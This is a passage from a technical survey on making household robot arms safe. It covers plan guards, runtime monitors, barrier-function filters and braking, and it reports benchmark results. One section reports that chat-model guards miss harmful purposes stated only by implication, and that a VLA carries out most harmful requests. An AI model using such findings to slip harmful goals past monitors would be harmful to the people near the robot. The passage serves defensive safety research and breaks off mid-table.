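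Das and colleagues designed 12 cases with this flaw, and the check passed the unsafe plan in all 12. The flaw also appeared in 2 of 14 cases that they ran with RoboGuard itself, although RoboGuard had written the correct rule. Five more of the 14 produced no verdict because the planner and the guard used different formats for the "inspect" command. Anyone who connects a guard to a planner has to decide how to handle a missing verdict, and the safe choice is to treat it as a refusal.

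Their remedy is to expand each action into the places the robot may pass through, then check the longer list. If the robot could take several routes, all of them must be safe, unless the guard can set the route. The logic check took 0.69 milliseconds on average, not counting the expansion. The method found a safe route in 72 of 90 tests on artificial maps with a hazard on the shortest route. For a plain ban on one place, deleting that place from the map before planning worked just as well and is much simpler. All these tests used stored maps, without a robot.

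This problem is harder for the kitchen arm. The instruction "Move the pan to the trivet" doesn't specify whether the pan will pass over Sam's chair. A conventional motion planner could give the guard its path in advance, but a VLA generates its path one action chunk at a time. So the guard can forbid the destination, but the safety filter has to protect anyone along the path.

### Checking again before each action

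A plan can also become unsafe after the guard has approved it. For example, turning on a microwave becomes dangerous if somebody leaves a fork inside. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. A vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties, looks up similar situations in a memory of earlier cases, and writes short conditions as program code. The guard then runs the code and blocks the action if a condition detects a risk.

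The same guard keeps a record of recent actions and checks three kinds of rule about their order:

- something must happen first, such as taking the fork out before turning on the microwave;
- something must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove;
- one action must come immediately after another.

The second kind of rule fixes a weakness in the hob formula above. That formula sets no deadline, so a plan that turned the hob off an hour later would satisfy it. When the robot breaks one of these rules, the guard inserts the missing action, then returns to the original plan.

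*RoboSafe* compares several guards on three planning systems in a simulated household. These are the averages for three of them:

| Guard | Hazardous instructions carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Hand-written rules (AgentSpec) | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| A model that judges each action (ThinkSafe) | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| The guard in *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 89.0% |

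ThinkSafe nearly matched the best guard in the first column, but it blocked about three quarters of harmless tasks, which is too many for practical use in a kitchen. The hand-written rules rarely blocked harmless tasks but missed most hazards that depended on the situation.

Rules about the order of steps remained difficult. On long tasks with such rules, the share of safe plans rose from 10% without a guard to 36.7% with the new one, so nearly two thirds were still unsafe or incomplete. The only evidence from real hardware is two demonstrations in which the guard stopped a small robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure below.

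### Watching the robot while it works

Qin and colleagues, whose separate control layer came up earlier, extend the checks to the whole time the robot is moving. Their framework treats each skill, such as grasping or navigating, as a package with a written record. The record states what must be true before the skill starts, what permissions it needs, how risky it is, whether the robot can undo it, and where it may run. A request from the planner then goes through up to five parts of the layer:

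1. **Admission** decides whether the robot may use this skill here at all.
2. **The policy check** looks at the particular request. It can allow or refuse it, ask a person, or change it, for example by lowering the speed and grip force because people share the room.
3. **Monitoring** compares what the robot is doing with the rules and with the progress it should be making.
4. **Recovery** responds to a failure or violation. It may try again a limited number of times, return to an earlier safe state or stop.
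5. **Human override** lets a person approve risky actions in advance, interrupt the robot or take control.

In one example, a robot fetches something from a shared workspace. The policy check approves the grasp at reduced force and speed. When a person then comes close, the monitor pauses the robot, and the robot resumes once the area is clear. A guard that checked only the plan would not have paused the robot, because the person arrived after that check.

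Qin and colleagues tested this in simulation with an arm on a mobile base, using 1,000 trials for each method. Half the trials included an action the robot was not authorized to take. The others started with a permitted action and introduced a problem partway through, such as too much force or a person coming close. A separate experiment introduced failures such as a missed grasp and measured how often the robot recovered.

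| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe execution continued | Recovered from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Constitution, in the style of AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Guard, in the style of RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
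| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The three strongest methods tied at 96.2% for interception before execution. The tie was inevitable because Qin and colleagues rebuilt the AutoRT and RoboGuard methods themselves and gave all three the same checking code, so it is little evidence of how the original systems perform. The other measures give a more useful comparison, because a check that ends when the robot starts moving cannot detect anything later. When the team removed only the monitor from their own framework, interception stayed the same, but detection fell to zero and unsafe execution continued every time. Removing only the recovery part cut successful recoveries to 31.1%.

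The 61.3% result also largely repeats an assumption built into the simulation. The team set the probability that the monitor notices each violation to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the type of site, and the average of these is 0.6. In a further test with the probability set to 1, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations and no unsafe execution continued. A real monitor that sensitive would probably raise many false alarms, which this test did not count. The experiment gives designers good reason to include a monitor, but it doesn't show how well one will work with real cameras and force sensors.

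The lowest detection rate, 24.8%, was for people coming close to the robot. The monitor checked for people only at sites marked as shared with humans, which accounted for a quarter of the trials, and detected them there about nine times out of ten. A kitchen should always count as shared, even if it is empty when a task begins.

Attempts to return to an earlier safe state worked 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills cannot be undone. The human override blocked every risky request that lacked approval. But a random number generator decided which requests to approve, so the test did not measure whether a busy cook would make good decisions.

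The framework also needs separate skills with written records, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a policy which turns images directly into movement doesn't have them. In the kitchen arm, the layer could check the planner's call to the VLA, "move the pan to the trivet", and set a speed limit for it. Once the VLA starts moving the arm, the monitor needs another way to detect whether the movement is going well.

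### Detecting failure from inside the movement model

A monitor can use the VLA's own internal activity. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) train simple linear models, called probes, to estimate from this activity how far the task has progressed. The monitor flags the run if the estimate departs from the expected course. This avoids running a second large model alongside the VLA.

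In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that estimates the current risk of failure from camera images, then predicts how the proposed action would change that risk, so it can warn of failure before the robot acts. They tested it with several policies in simulation and on real robots.

Speed matters for both. Li and colleagues point out that a monitor can take so long to diagnose a problem that it fails to prevent a collision. Some systems therefore skip the diagnosis and return the robot to a safe state when it stalls, leaving slower models to work out misunderstandings afterwards.

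These progress monitors learn to recognise when a task is going wrong. They would not flag the kitchen arm for smoothly handing Sam a knife, because the task itself is going well.

### Harm that the request only implies

Some requests are dangerous only because of their purpose, such as turning on a stove to burn someone. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether VLAs and guards respond to such a purpose.

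They added a reason to each instruction for five tasks in a simulated kitchen. Every harmful reason came in three versions, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or stated as the goal. They compared these with a harmless reason of similar length. The task, objects and scene stayed the same, so only the wording could change the result. After two language models checked the reasons, 51 sets remained.

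The purpose made little difference to Physical Intelligence's π0.5, one of the two VLAs. It completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% with a harmful one, even when the harm was explicit in the instruction. The other, OpenVLA-OFT, had been trained on one short instruction per task and could not handle the extra sentence. It completed none of its 560 runs with a reason, harmless or harmful, so a test that used only harmful requests would have given it a perfect safety score.

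Three text guards, all built for chatbots, checked the same instructions. The last column shows how often human annotators recognised the harmful intent in a sample.

| Wording of the harm | Flagged by the guards | π0.5 runs completed with no flag | Recognised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0–6% | 87–95% | 82% |
| Stated as a fact | 0–33% | 66–97% | 96% |
| Announced as the goal | 92–98% | 3–11% | 100% |

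The guards therefore responded mostly to blunt wording. People recognised most of the cases where the harmful purpose was only implied, so ambiguity is a weak reason for a guard to let them pass. But people also saw harm in 10% of the harmless instructions, so even human judgement would cause some needless refusals.

Part of the problem was calibration, since the guards' thresholds came from ordinary chat messages. Karne and Balaji set new thresholds using harmless robot instructions. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of these instructions, the guards still let through 50% to 90% of the runs with implied harm. Getting that share below 50% for most guards meant wrongly flagging about 10% of harmless instructions, which would be about five mistaken refusals a day in a household that makes 50 daily requests.

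A guard might instead look for harmful intent in the VLA's internal activity. Simple probes could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language and vision-language models from which the two VLAs were built. After robot training, the AUROC for implied harm was 0.20 lower for π0.5 and 0.27 lower for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with drops of 0.03 and 0.14 for explicitly stated harm. Robot training thus had the largest effect on detecting implied harm, where the text guards were also weakest. The VLAs may still encode harmful intent in a form that simple probes can't detect, and some of the original signal may have come from telltale words.

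The study covers one simulated kitchen, five tasks and two VLAs, both adapted to that set of tasks. Other VLAs may respond to purpose more than these did. Guards can also improve. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar weakness in guards for chat models. After Karne trained one guard on several wordings of each request, the guard caught 89% of the harmful requests the model would have answered, up from 24%.

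### A movement model is not a second guard

These VLAs output only movements, so they can't refuse in words as a chat model can. The robot has to learn a movement that serves as a refusal. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HazardArena* with pairs of tasks that need the same skill but differ in danger, such as plugging something into a harmless slot or into a power socket.

They first trained a VLA only on the safe tasks and ran it on a real arm. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks, and the skills it had learned from them also let it complete 39.6% of the dangerous ones. They then added examples in which the robot begins a dangerous task, stops before completing it and returns to its resting position. Dangerous completions fell to 0.4%, and safe completions stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

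This strong result shows that training can teach a VLA to refuse. But the refusal examples came from the same family of scenarios as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training works when the danger is visible or obvious from the words, but is brittle when recognizing the danger depends on finer distinctions of meaning.

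A vision-language model tested as an outside judge caught every fire hazard but wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in that category. It caught none of the cases of property damage, so a household that relied on it would need a separate rule about valuables.

A designer who pairs a guard with a trained VLA can't rely on the VLA to refuse the harmful requests that the guard lets through. A policy like π0.5 completes about 95% of those requests and fails at the rest through clumsiness, so better movement skills would lead it to complete more of them. Refusal training is worth adding, but designers should rely on it only for the kinds of danger it has been tested on.

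The planner is a better place for a second check because it works in language and can refuse requests. In Ravichandran and colleagues' simulations, the planner alone refused almost 99% of plainly worded harmful requests. The steps it sends to the VLA usually leave out the reason for a request. If a user says "turn on the front burner" and explains why, the step includes only the instruction to turn on the burner. Even a VLA that had learned to refuse harmful purposes would not have the information it needed to do so.

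RoboGuard's protected model can't judge the purpose either, because it never receives the user's words. This makes it hard to manipulate, but it means the kitchen arm needs two separate checks. The first should read the full request, including the reason, though it may miss a harmful purpose if the wording is mild. The second should ignore the request and apply the rules to the scene. If Sam is sitting on the counter beside the hob, the second check can forbid lighting the burner, whatever reason the user gives.

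Both checks miss some harms. Karne and Balaji note that the context that makes an act harmful may not be visible in the scene, and they suggest that guards may need to reason about an action's consequences. A household profile can supply some of that context, such as an allergy or a child's age. But if the danger depends on something nobody has recorded, such as a guest's habit of leaning on the hob, a request to turn on the burner will pass both checks and the arm will carry it out.

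## Limiting the robot's motion

To protect a hand in the pan's path, the safety filter usually uses a control barrier function (CBF), which sets a speed limit based on the distance to an obstacle.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

The engineer first defines a safe set, which contains every state where a function h is zero or more. To keep the robot's hand out of a circle with centre c and radius r, h can be the distance from the hand's position x to the edge of the circle:

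h = |x − c| − r.

A rule that applied only at the edge would demand an instant stop there. A rule that never let h shrink would stop the arm from working near anything. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out a condition between these extremes. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as the margin gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is now a rate constant. If the margin starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

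Suppose the robot's hand is 0.3 m from the centre of a keep-out circle with a radius of 0.2 m, so the margin h is 0.1 m. If α is 2 per second, the hand may approach the circle at no more than 0.2 m/s. When the margin shrinks to 0.05 m, the limit drops to 0.1 m/s. If a push puts the hand 0.02 m inside the circle, h is −0.02 m and the same condition requires the hand to move out at 0.04 m/s or faster.

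The filter then computes the permitted command that is closest to the VLA's. If u₀ is the velocity the VLA proposes and n is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the centre of the circle to the hand, the problem is to

minimise |u − u₀|² subject to n · u ≥ −αh.

With a single limit, the answer is a formula:

u = u₀ + max(0, −αh − n · u₀) n.

If the VLA's command is within the limit, the correction is zero. If the command is instead 0.5 m/s towards the centre and 0.3 m/s sideways, n · u₀ is −0.5, and the correction is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 m/s away from the circle. The hand then approaches at 0.2 m/s and still moves sideways at 0.3 m/s.

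When the robot must account for several obstacles or several parts of its arm, it solves a small optimisation program instead of using the formula. This is still fast; in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, a program with five limits took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps on a laptop processor.

An obstacle moving towards the arm tightens the limit. If the circle surrounds the cook's hand and the hand is approaching at 0.3 m/s, the arm has to back away at 0.1 m/s to keep the margin from shrinking faster than 0.2 m/s. A filter that ignored the hand's velocity would let the arm keep moving towards the hand.

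The closest permitted command also may not steer the robot around an obstacle, as Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. An arm heading straight for the circle slows down in front of it and can stall there.

### Room to brake

The proof that the margin stays positive assumes correct perception, a correct model of how the arm moves, and enough braking power. The calculation above assumed the arm could change speed instantly. An arm carrying hot oil can't do that, and if it brakes at 1 m/s², as in the earlier examples, the choice of α becomes important.

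Suppose the arm heads straight for the circle at 0.5 m/s. With α = 2, the filter starts to slow it 25 cm from the edge. Staying at the limit requires a deceleration of α times the speed, which starts at 1 m/s², the most the arm can manage, and falls as the arm slows. With α = 10, the value in *VLSA*, the filter would start only 5 cm from the edge and require a deceleration of 5 m/s². A high α lets an arm work close to obstacles but leaves it little room to brake.

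Even α = 2 fails if the obstacle appears late, for example when the cook's hand comes into view 10 cm from a pan that needs 12.5 cm to stop. The correction problem then has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general risk when safety limits conflict with the motors' limits.

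Ames and colleagues describe a barrier that takes braking into account. The engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking hard, and h becomes the smallest margin the robot would have at any moment during it. For braking in a straight line from speed v with deceleration a,

h = current margin − v²/(2a).

For the arm 10 cm from the cook's hand, this gives 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025 m, so the arm is already outside the safe set. With this barrier, the arm would slow down in time for any obstacle its cameras had been able to see. It would still need a lower speed limit where a hand could appear suddenly.

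*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) uses a backup controller in a similar way. A state counts as safe if the backup controller could bring the robot from there to a known safe region within a set time, without violating a safety constraint on the way. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore always has at least one safe command, the one the backup controller would give.

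They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, which walked around an obstacle. Their filter treated the robot as a point that drives forward and turns. Real legs follow such commands only roughly, so they added a way to allow for the difference. Filters for VLAs also make simplifying assumptions. The guarantee in *VLPSA*, for example, holds only if the motors follow the commanded velocities closely enough, which is harder with a heavy pan in the gripper.

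Designers also need to know what a filter does when it finds no safe command. In that case, the filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* logs the problem and carries out the VLA's original command, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when the robot is working beside a cook.

### Choosing which object to avoid

A kitchen counter holds dozens of objects, and the arm has to touch some of them. At the start of each run, *VLSA* uses a vision-language model to identify the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. It then locates the obstacle with a detector and depth measurements, as does the moving-hazard filter described earlier, which builds on *VLSA*. The software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. A second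 ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two ellipsoids.

The team tested the filter on π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built for the purpose. It has 1,600 runs over 32 scenes, each with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. With the filter, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The policy's task success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide or block the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

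The guarantee covers only the gripper and the one named object, and it holds only if the two ellipsoids enclose them completely. *VLSA* attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, in which the model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software made it look smaller than it was. Discarding the outer points removes stray measurements, but it could also remove the points on a saucepan's handle. In other collisions, a part of the arm above the gripper hit something. *VLSA* also describes running the filter on a real arm but gives no collision rates for those runs.

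An average collision rate can hide naming errors. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* reports 6 runs out of 624 in which the same plausible but wrong name made the filter guard a different object, but the overall collision rate was the same as with the correct names.

### Protecting the whole arm and what it holds

The same filter protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. With perception held constant, this reduced collisions with stationary objects from 31.31% to 25.19% of runs, without significantly changing task success.

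*VLPSA* covers the whole arm and doesn't need anyone to name an obstacle. It keeps hundreds of points on the arm's surface away from every surface that the depth sensors detect. To do so with a single function, it uses a method from *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which solves Poisson's equation in the free space around the robot:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0,

where h is 0 on the surface of every obstacle. In two dimensions, the solution resembles a rubber sheet that someone has pinned down along the edges of the obstacles and pushed up from below. It is zero at each obstacle and positive everywhere between them.

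When the robot picks something up, the software adds points on the surface of a box around the held object, so the far end of a long pan gets the same protection as the gripper.

Computing h on a grid of 1 cm cells across the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds per update, which is far too slow for a filter. Combining 3 cm cells across the workspace with 1 cm cells around the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

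*VLPSA* compares its filter with the older one from *VLSA* on SafeLIBERO. It gives the *VLSA* filter the correct name of each obstacle and counts collisions in a new way, so its results differ from those above.

| Filter on π0.5 | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Gripper avoids one named object | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
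| Whole arm, without held objects | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held objects | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The full version had a third as many collisions as the older filter, but it completed fewer tasks, and their safe success rates were about equal. It did worst on tasks that varied the object to pick up, where success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0%. Safe success on those tasks still rose, from 20.8% to 38.2%, because many of the unfiltered successes involved a collision. Leaving out the held object nearly tripled the number of collisions.

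Some collisions remained because the sensors did not detect an obstacle or because a held object slipped in the gripper. Others came from the way the simulator handles contact. In a demonstration on a real arm, the filter kept h positive while the robot put a banana in a bowl, even though a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The demonstration did not include failure rates.

The real arm also had to be allowed to touch the banana, so the software deleted everything inside a box around the banana, and another around the bowl, from its map of obstacles. This could also delete a child's fingers if they were on the banana. A kitchen arm would need a separate check for hands inside those boxes.

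### Using the policy's own attention

A vision-language model is too slow to choose the obstacles again at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the information from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the movement it is computing. Park and colleagues found that a few heads in π0.5 concentrated on the object the arm was about to touch.

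Their filter uses one of these heads to find the target, then treats every other object it is tracking as an obstacle. To score each object, it adds up the attention on that object over recent images and divides the total by the object's area in the picture, so that a large pot doesn't score highest just because of its size. The object with the highest score becomes the target, but if the two highest scores are close, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

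Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared their filter with a single limit that had the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. These are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks:

| Filter on π0.5 | Still obstacles: collisions | Safe success | Moving obstacles: collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
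| One limit, fixed at the start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Attention and tracking | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

The attention-guided filter's large advantage with moving obstacles may come mostly from tracking them, since any limit that stays in place when the obstacle moves will fail. With still obstacles, the filter did slightly worse than the fixed limit, though the fixed limit had perfect information.

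Filtering lowered the success rate on some tasks. With moving obstacles, success on tasks with varied layouts fell from 86.5% without a filter to 66.5% with one, and success on the longest tasks fell from 63.5% to 45.5%. Safe success rose in both groups.

Relying on the VLA's attention also makes the filter less independent of the model it is supposed to correct. In a separate analysis of 80 runs, Park and colleagues found that early attention to the right object predicted success with an AUROC of 0.89. The VLA's attention is therefore least reliable in the runs where the VLA is most likely to fail. If the VLA mistook the cook's fingers for the handle of a spoon, the filter might exempt the fingers from its limits.

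The filter covers only the gripper, and all the tests were in simulation. Park and colleagues call their barrier "a practical safety margin", not a formal proof of safety. Their tracker was trained to find the benchmark's movable objects, so a kitchen version would have to be trained to track hands.

### How much error a filter can tolerate

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* measures the effect of misplacing the ellipsoid that sets the limit. The filter kept 92.0% of its reduction in collisions when the ellipsoid was shifted by 25 mm, and 72.6% when it was shifted by 50 mm. It kept only 27.6% when the hazard moved 50 mm and the ellipsoid stayed in place.

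An engineer can enlarge the keep-out region to allow for such errors. If the position of the cook's hand could be wrong by 2.5 cm, the 10 cm margin in the earlier calculation becomes 7.5 cm and the speed limit falls from 0.2 to 0.15 m/s.

Delay is harder to account for. That filter updates the hazard's position four times a second, and the hazards in its benchmark move at 5 cm/s, so they travel just over 1 cm between updates. A child running at 1.5 m/s would travel 37.5 cm. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would work around children, or around a cook who reaches quickly across the counter.

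Tests of the same filter provide some of the few counts from real hardware. Over four tasks, a person carried a bottle or box across the path of a small robot arm. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without.

A filter could also predict the consequences of each movement. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how well this would work with perfect predictions by using the simulator to look ahead. The filter first simulates the next half second of the VLA's proposed movement. If the movement breaks a limit, the filter simulates 15 alternatives from the VLA and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it tries lifting the gripper either straight up or away from the nearest object.

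A run counted as unsafe if the robot

- moved an object it had no reason to touch by more than 5 mm,
- pressed on something with more than 200 newtons,
- hit itself, or
- tilted a held object too far.

With exact predictions, π0.5's share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0% on the LIBERO-10 task set and by 11.5 percentage points on the LIBERO-Spatial set. Its success rate on LIBERO-10 fell from 88.0% to 83.0%.

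Bolla then added small errors to the positions of objects. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of the loss came from the 5 mm limit, because a position error can make an object appear to have moved already, which prevents the filter from detecting real movement. Without that effect, the losses were still 39% and 21%, respectively. A filter that has to predict small contacts evidently needs far better measurements than one that keeps the arm clear of an object.

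The median error can also be misleading. One system that read positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 mm. The safety rate was 6.5 percentage points lower with this system than with random errors that had a similar median. A camera system for the kitchen arm should therefore be judged by its worst errors as well as its typical ones.

A robot in a real kitchen has no exact simulator, so Bolla also trained models to predict whether a movement would be unsafe. They recognised dangerous situations well, with an AUROC of up to 0.864, but a model given no information about the proposed movement did equally well. When the models ranked the 16 movements available in one situation, their AUROC was between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. When the VLA's first choice was unsafe but a safe alternative existed, the best model picked a safe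 movement 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice.

Good fallback movements reduce the need to rank alternatives. When the filter tried only the two lifting movements, without ranking alternatives, its safety rate came within 0.8 percentage points of the full version's on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. It still needed the exact simulator to determine when to use those movements. The full filter was far too slow on the computer used in the experiment, taking 5 to 8 seconds to choose a replacement for a movement that lasts a quarter of a second.

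### Dangers that distances can't express

Barrier functions of this kind limit where the arm goes and how fast it approaches things. As Bolla notes, they don't predict contact forces or what happens to objects the arm pushes. If the kitchen arm pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack, it can stay well clear of the cook while the other plates slide off the counter onto the cook's foot.

A keep-out region also doesn't help when the task requires contact. To wipe a child's face, the arm has to touch the child, and the danger is that it will press too hard. Such tasks need limits on force, like those in the standards for robots that work beside people.

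Larger clearances for hot pans and knives work only if another part of the system recognises the hazard, and they cannot determine whether a four-year-old should have the knife.

Some dangers don't involve the arm moving. If the planner leaves out the step of turning off the hob, the oil can catch fire while the arm rests in its corner with every margin positive.

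## When an enforced rule and the trained policy conflict

When a safety filter changes a command, the VLA gets no message about it. Its next input is a camera image from a position its own command wouldn't have led to, and it must continue from there. This often does little harm to task performance. In the *VLSA* tests, π0.5 completed more tasks with the filter than without it.

The rule layer and the policy can interfere with each other. Experiments on real robot arms show that the rule layer's corrections can ruin a task the policy could otherwise finish. Mathematicians have proved that a safety filter can hold a simple controller at a standstill forever. Simulations show that a humanoid sometimes falls over when ordered to stop. So far, people have only argued about whether a robot should ever break a safety rule to prevent a worse accident.

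### Corrections that push the policy off course

A policy trained by imitation learns what to do only from positions its demonstrators passed through. If they always carried the pan straight from the hob to the trivet, the training data contain no examples that start 20 cm to the left of that line. A rule-enforcing filter that pushes the arm there protects the cook's elbow but causes distribution shift, so the policy has to extrapolate from its training data to continue.

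In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this conflict harms a policy's performance. They used diffusion policies, which produce an action chunk by gradually refining random noise, and trained them on 200 human demonstrations for each of three standard simulated tasks. They then added a moving ball to the table and ran each policy 100 times with different filters. One filter was a barrier function, and the other only slowed the arm along its planned path.

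| Filter | Lift | Can | Square | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking on the path, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Braking on the path, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking barely reduced the policy's performance, but the barrier function made the policy nearly useless. The 4% figure is extreme and comes from one barrier design and an obstacle that kept coming back.

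The gap was smaller on a real arm, but still large. The robot had to put red blocks in a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. It succeeded in 43% of runs with the barrier function, 80% with braking, and 77% with no filter. Recordings of the gripper's path show the barrier function pushing the arm out of the region that the demonstrations covered. The policy often failed to recover, and usually took a few seconds when it did recover. Römer and colleagues designed the braking method and ran only about 30 trials per filter, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

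π0.5 did better with a barrier filter in the *VLSA* tests because the obstacles there stood still and hitting one could spoil the task. π0.5 has also learned from far more varied data than the block-sorting robot's policy, which was trained on 50 demonstrations of one task.

### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues call their method path-consistent safety filtering (PACS). It never changes where the arm goes, only how fast it gets there.

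The software first turns the action chunk into a smooth path that passes through every position in the chunk and stays within the joints' speed and acceleration limits. A checker, which can run 1,000 times a second, then tests one short step along this path followed by a complete stop, also on the path. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during that movement and all the space a person could reach in the same time, allowing for sensor delay and measurement errors. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that passed the previous check.

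The arm therefore always has an approved stop available, which is the core of the safety proof. The proof holds only if people move no faster than the software assumes and measurement errors stay within their stated limits.

Such worst-case reasoning can make a robot very cautious. In the earlier calculation, the gap between a child running at 1.5 m/s and a braking pan shrank by 0.875 m. If the checker assumes a child could reach that speed instantly, it has to stop the pan whenever a child is within about 0.9 m, even if the child is sitting still.

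Two features keep the policy in situations similar to those it was trained on. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the arm changes its input little. The filter also plans through the whole action chunk. A version that handled one action at a time averaged only 41% to 44% in the simulated tasks.

The limit depends on the task. The filter allows no contact while the robot sorts blocks. When the robot takes a block from someone's hand, contact is likely, so the filter limits the impact energy to 0.265 joules if the hand can move away and 0.014 joules if it is trapped against something. For a fork near someone's eyes, the limit is 0.001 joules. If the moving part of the arm had an effective mass of 2 kg, these three limits would correspond to speeds of about 0.51, 0.12 and 0.03 m/s (from E = ½mv²).

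| Real task and policy | Success without a filter | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
| Taking a block from a hand, small VLA | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding a printed face with a cut-out mouth, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

No run broke its limit with PACS, but every run did without it. The standard is strict, because any moment when a harmful collision was still possible counts as a violation, even if none happened.

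### When the obstacle stays where it is

Braking works when the obstacle moves away. If the cook puts a mixing bowl between the hob and the trivet, the arm stops short of the bowl and waits, holding the hot pan, until someone moves the bowl. Römer and colleagues built PACS for moving obstacles and left stationary ones to future work. *Intervention-Robust VLA*, which shares two authors with the PACS paper, argues that braking cannot help when the robot has to leave its path to finish the task, but it did not test PACS on such a task.

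It did test a barrier filter. Two VLAs each attempted two tasks 20 times on a real arm, with an object blocking the arm's direct path in every run. Without the filter, the arm hit the object every time, though it sometimes still finished the task. With the filter, it never hit the object.

| VLA and task | Success without a filter, always with a collision | Success with the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
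| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% |
| π0.5, closing a drawer | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% |
| GR00T N1.5, closing a drawer | 70% | 40% |

Safe success rose from zero in all four cases, but π0.5 finished only one run in 20 on each task. It also made less progress before failing. On the sponge task, its average score for partial completion fell from 0.38 to 0.13. The same filter hurt GR00T N1.5's performance much less, so the damage also depends on the policy.

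Both models had trained on scenes that contained such objects, but the objects were never in the way, so the models had learned to work beside an obstacle and had no examples of going around one. More varied demonstrations can fix much of this.

For the kitchen arm, the better correction depends on what is in the way. The arm should wait for a hand, which will probably move within a second or two, but it has to go round a bowl or ask for help, because the bowl won't move. A filter could brake the arm first, then request a new route from the planner if the path hasn't cleared after a few seconds, but neither study tested this combination.

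### Stalling in front of an obstacle

A barrier filter lets the arm leave its path, but the arm can still get stuck. In this example, the keep-out circle from the previous section has a radius of 0.2 m, α is 2 per second, and the robot's hand is 0.3 m from the centre. The goal is directly behind the circle, 0.3 m beyond the centre. A simple controller replaces the VLA and commands motion straight towards the goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, with 0.6 m/s at 0.6 m away.

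The controller's command points exactly at the centre of the circle, so the filter's correction points straight backwards and reduces the speed without adding any sideways movement.

| Distance to the edge | Speed the controller commands | Speed the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
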